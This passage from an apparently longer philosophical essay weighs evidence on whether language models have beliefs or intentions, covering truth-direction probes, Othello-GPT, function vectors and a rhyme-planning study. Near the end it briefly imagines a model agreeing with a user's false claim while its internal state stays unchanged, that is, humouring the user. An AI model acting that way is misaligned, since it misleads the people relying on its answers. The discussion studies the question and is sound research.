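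Williams seems to now give more weight to this problem. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, Williams said the main challenge was that these models work only with text. In the abstract of the version published in *Mind & Language*, which appears on PhilPeople, Williams says that any case for real-world content "requires carefully eliminating alternative, more deflationary, content assignments", but still calls such content "a live empirical possibility".

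### A more confident case

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a more favourable verdict on representation. They take five conditions from different theories and argue that LLMs meet all of them. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect the model's behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from something like a selection process.

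One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists didn't include the rules or any description of the board. The model still learned to produce mostly legal moves, and probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from its internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

This is a favourable case for the idea that predicting text can lead a model to represent something else, because the legal moves depend on the state of the board. But it is unusual because the moves so far completely determine what is on the board, whereas a body of text can be wrong about Poland. As Millière and Buckner say of probes in general, finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite further studies to support the claim that a model's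 output depends on its internal states.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a stronger conclusion than Williams partly because they use different criteria. They treat mirroring the world and affecting behaviour as separate conditions, and they count studies of how models handle colour and direction as evidence of mirroring. Williams asks whether the relations that mirror the world are the same ones that affect the output, and whether the model succeeds because of what those relations mirror. Someone could accept that LLMs meet both of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions and still not know the answers to Williams's questions.

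Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about whether LLMs have beliefs concern dispositions to act. They ask whether an LLM's outputs are stable enough to make sense as attempts to reach goals, and they find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive. So even if Williams's doubts about representation turned out to be excessive, Goldstein and Levinstein would still consider it an open question whether LLMs have beliefs.

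### Training or use?

Williams has since questioned whether training is the right basis for identifying a model's task. The programme of the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology lists a talk by Williams on 2 July, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*. An etiological function is one that something has because of its history, as in the frog example. In the abstract, Williams argues that this idea suits animals better than AI systems, which people make and use for their own purposes.

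He proposes "deployment functions" instead. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is its function, even if training rewarded it only for producing likely text. A part's function is whatever it does that helps the whole system do its job.

A part can have a function even if nobody knows what it does. Williams gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and Williams thinks their wanting this is enough to give the minerals the function of forming those plates. Similarly, a state inside a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about Poland without any engineer knowing that the state exists. If it carried the wrong information,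 it would misrepresent Poland.

Williams's main argument for the change is that it fits what interpretability researchers want to explain. They mostly want to know why a model does well or badly at the tasks people now use it for, which may not be the tasks its training rewarded.

This would change the verdict on Kraków. If people use a model to look up capitals, "Warsaw" becomes a mistake as soon as the capital moves, whether or not the model has been fine-tuned. It would also weaken Williams's complaint about how Chen and colleagues scored their models, if people were using those models to answer geography questions.

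But the new view is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model has beliefs of its own. Two people could use the same model for different purposes, one to check facts and the other to write dialogue for a character who gets them wrong, and the same internal state might then represent different things for each of them. A person's beliefs about Warsaw don't usually depend on what somebody else is using that person for. Williams prefers deployment functions because they serve the aims of people who study and repair AI systems, so someone who wants to know whether a model believes anything may need a different account of what its states are about.

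## Whether internal states play the role of beliefs or of intentions

An internal state that represents Poland could be a belief about Poland, part of a plan for what to write next, or something with a role that no human mental state plays. To find out which, researchers have to look at what produces the state and how it affects the model's output.

### True and false inside the network

On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams described one line of evidence for belief-like states. A model's internal state looks different when it reads a statement it will treat as false than when it reads one it will treat as true. Researchers can also push one kind of state towards the other, and the model then answers as if, say, Paris weren't the capital of France.

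Williams named no study, but Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did experiments like this on Llama 2 models of three sizes. They gave the models simple sentences about which city is in which country, what Spanish words mean, or which of two numbers is larger. They recorded the network's activity at the full stop, where it seems to gather information about the whole sentence. They then calculated a "truth direction":

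truth direction = average state for true sentences − average state for false sentences

A probe can classify a new sentence by how far the model's internal state for that sentence lies along this direction. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the statements about Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy.

To find out whether the models used this information, Marks and Tegmark asked them to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction to the model's state when a statement was false, and subtracted it when a statement was true. A score of 0 meant that this did nothing, and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the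 change raises the second figure to 0.53. Then the score is:

(0.53 + 0.6) ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.81

The inputs here are invented, but when Marks and Tegmark used a direction learned from sentences about cities and their negations, the largest model did score 0.81 for false statements and 0.95 for true ones.

Marks and Tegmark's probes give good evidence that the models weren't only registering how likely a sentence was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some sentences of this kind. The evidence from altering the models' states is weaker, because adding the direction for likely text also made the largest model label false statements as true, with a score of 0.68. Marks and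 Tegmark couldn't explain why this worked so well, and they tested it only on statements without "not", for which truth and likelihood almost coincide.

All their sentences were also uncontroversial, so they couldn't distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe. Williams has a similar problem telling facts about Poland from patterns in what people write about it.

Later studies have found limits to these truth directions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of several models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true, and they handled both kinds of sentence well only from the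 middle layers on. In the early layers, the probes may have picked up something like whether the city and the country go together.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall the answer, and that they fail when it has to work the answer out, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. This doesn't clearly count against belief, since a person who knows where all five cities are may have no belief about how many are in Germany until they count.

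*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, found that a single direction captured less of the difference between true and false when a model had learned fewer of the facts. On the podcast, Williams was careful to talk about statements that a model treats as false, which may not be the ones that are false. This is the right distinction for belief, because beliefs can be false.

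Shanahan argued that the mechanisms of a model that only predicts text can't in themselves be sensitive to truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way they could become so. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. A very small network trained on such text first memorised individual facts and, much later, learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues found support for this pattern in ordinary pre-trained models too. Shanahan could reply that such a model is only classifying the kind of text it is given, but here it does so by comparing the text with facts it has memorised.

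### What a belief would have to do

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about facts the model should have information about. Coherence means that it changes appropriately when someone negates, rephrases or combines statements. Uniformity means that it works the same way across different subjects. Use means that the model relies on it as a belief when producing text. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

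Accuracy isn't enough by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from over 80 per cent on common facts to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because the property "most Westerners believe this" may be nearly as consistent across sentences as "this is true".

Marks and Tegmark's truth directions do well on accuracy and, at least in larger models, fairly well on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction can differ between sentences about cities and the negations of those sentences. But they think uniformity depends partly on researchers' tools, and that with better tools researchers might find a single system where they find several with today's probes.

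The evidence on how models use these internal states is narrower than it looks, because Marks and Tegmark only had the models label statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Researchers would then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, the state would be influencing its advice as a belief does, even though nobody had asked the model whether anything was true.

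For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein would also want the degrees of confidence to obey the laws of probability. A model's confidence that Paris is in France and its confidence that Paris isn't in France should add up to 1, for example. One might hope to read these degrees off the truth direction, since a probe can turn a distance d along it into a number between 0 and 1:

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A distance of 1 gives 0.73. But if researchers double the length of the vector they measure against, the same state gives 0.88, and the probe still classifies every sentence as before. So the number partly depends on the researchers' choice of length, much as the earlier figures depended on temperature. There would be better evidence for a credence if the model used these distances, for instance by accepting riskier bets on statements further along the direction.

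### Williams's five marks of intention

Williams's most detailed study of a mental state in language models is his preprint on intentions, for which PhilPeople still listed no journal in June 2026. Like Herrmann and Levinstein, he works from a list of features. He draws heavily on the philosopher of action Michael Bratman and doesn't present the list as an agreed definition.

Human intentions have a directive function, and they can be about the next second, like an intention to click one's fingers, or about retiring decades from now. They can be as specific as a dancer's next movement or as abstract as getting a well-paid job. They also involve commitment. Someone may want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight, but intending to eat the cake settles the matter, and people don't usually reopen such questions without a reason. Intentions also guide further planning. If you intend to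 go on holiday next summer, you need to buy tickets and avoid agreeing to be somewhere else.

Williams looks for these features in two kinds of internal state. Eric Todd and colleagues describe one kind in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). If you give a model the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", it will probably answer "down". Todd and colleagues identified the parts of the network that contributed most to success at such a task, averaged the output of each over many examples, and added the averages. When they inserted the resulting vector into a model that was processing the word "common" without any examples, the model produced "rare". Other vectors made models translate English into Spanish or name a country's capital.

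A function vector resembles an intention because it seems to represent a general task and makes the model carry it out. But it may be less abstract than an intention. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word has much the same intention whichever format the question takes. Opiełka and colleagues also found other vectors that represented concepts more consistently across formats.

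### The rabbit couplet

Williams's other candidate comes from 2025 research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers replaced parts of a model with simpler parts trained to do the same job, and traced how the model's "features", roughly what philosophers call representations, affected one another. An output feature is one that makes a particular output more likely.

Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. This feature influenced the words leading up to the rhyme and made Claude more likely to end on "rabbit". There was also evidence that a feature for rhyming with "it" activated the features for possible endings, much as a goal leads someone to consider ways of achieving it. Williams thinks this is fairly strong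 evidence of planning, as opposed to improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme only when one is needed.

Commitment is harder to find, because features for "habit" and "grab it" were active at the same time as the one for "rabbit", and all three seemed to affect what the model wrote. A person might want to spend the same week in Denmark, Thailand and the United States, but wouldn't normally intend to do all three. Claude's features seem more like these competing wishes than a decision between them. Williams accepts that researchers may still find a state that settles the matter. But he suspects the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and leaning towards several good endings may be all the task requires.

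Williams also mentions that the model may end the poem differently on another run. This seems weaker evidence against commitment, because if the software always picked the most likely word, the poem would end the same way each time, but the rival features could be just as active.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think people are more like Claude than Williams suggests. People often keep a Plan B in mind and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. This shows that an active alternative doesn't rule out commitment. But someone with a Plan B has still chosen Plan A, and the rhyming study doesn't seem to show that "rabbit" had been chosen in this sense. It might only have been the strongest of several candidates.

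### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

These states may be directive only some of the time. A chatbot processes a user's whole message before it starts to answer, so a function vector might become active halfway through the message, when the model isn't choosing any words. Williams suggests that the vector may then have a descriptive function, perhaps recording that the message contains pairs of opposites. Once the model is writing, the same vector may have the directive function of making the model produce an opposite.

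If this is right, belief-like and intention-like states don't always involve different vectors. Researchers would have to say when a vector was active as well as what it represented. In the poem, the "rabbit" feature appears just before the model starts writing, which makes it easier to see as directive.

Williams adds that if a state's function depends on what training selected it for, these states may be directive in some models and not in others.

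### A mixed verdict

Williams calls the result "a mixed bag". He finds reasonable evidence for directive function, planning, and some range in time and abstraction, but much less for commitment. The range in time is also small by human standards. According to Friedman and Duede, the states he cites concern outputs at least ten tokens ahead.

Williams doubts that "Do language models have intentions?" has a clear yes-or-no answer. If an intention is a state with a cluster of features, and a model's states have some of them, it may be more informative to say which ones than to decide whether the states count as intentions. Williams and Bayne treated assertion in a similar way, and were open to treating belief that way too.

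The more positive paper, "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", responds to the argument that AI models can't author artworks because they lack intentions. Williams and his co-authors conclude that any remaining barrier to machine authorship is unlikely to be a lack of intentions. They say only that some models may have the relevant intentions, so Williams hasn't necessarily changed his mind.

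Williams also co-wrote "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy", a paper about research that tries to explain how neural networks work. Its abstract does not specifically discuss belief, but argues that philosophers should help interpretability researchers clarify their concepts and refine their methods, as Williams tries to do for the concept of intention.

### Applying the method to belief

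Williams hasn't published a similar study of belief, so how one would go has to be inferred. The obvious candidate for a belief would be a model's state along a truth direction. Researchers would need to show that this state had a descriptive function, that it changed in response to evidence and otherwise stayed fairly stable, and that it affected more than answers to true-or-false questions.

For example, they could show a model a credible news report that Poland had moved its capital to Kraków. Its state for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" should then move towards false. If a user merely insisted on the change, as in the conversations about Barcelona, the state should stay roughly where it was. If it did so even while the model agreed with the user, that would suggest the model was humouring them. Poulis and colleagues cite a study by Schouten and others in which adding a premise before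 a statement could shift a probe's output for that statement. This shows that context can affect these states, but not that they respond more to good evidence than to pressure.

Belief might be easier to find than intention in one respect. Having "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" active together looks like a failure to commit, but someone can reasonably divide their confidence between incompatible possibilities, such as a credence of 0.7 that Poland's capital is Warsaw and 0.3 that it is Kraków. A network that keeps several options open might therefore have something like credences even if it had no intentions. Researchers would still have to show that the strengths of these states represented how likely the possibilities were, and not just the model's tendency to write certain words.

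### Are these methods too fragile?

Friedman and Duede object that examining internal states in a few narrow tasks can't establish that a model has beliefs. They point out that people can accept something without believing it, as a lawyer might take a client's innocence for granted in court and doubt it at home. What someone accepts can depend on their practical situation, whereas their beliefs should depend on the evidence and stay much the same across settings. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false can't show whether a model believes the sentences or only accepts them.

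They want researchers to start by studying a model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. They compare this with research on electric fish. Biologists watched the fish catch prey to work out what different electrical signals were for, and this led them to discover how the fish filtered the signals.

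This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about belief from Marks and Tegmark's experiments alone. Poulis and colleagues give it some support, since they found that just asking a model to judge whether statements were correct changed its truth directions. But the objection has less force against Williams, who doesn't claim that matching some features of a mental state is enough to have that state. Friedman and Duede call his approach "measured, thoughtful, and promising", and accept that research on internal states is worth pursuing.

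Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has beliefs either, since the model may only have learned how believers talk. Researchers could instead use Friedman and Duede's distinction to design better experiments on internal states. They could tell a model that a mistake about Poland's capital would have very serious consequences, without giving it any new evidence, and see whether its state for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" changed. If only its willingness to answer changed, the state would look more like a belief than like mere acceptance.
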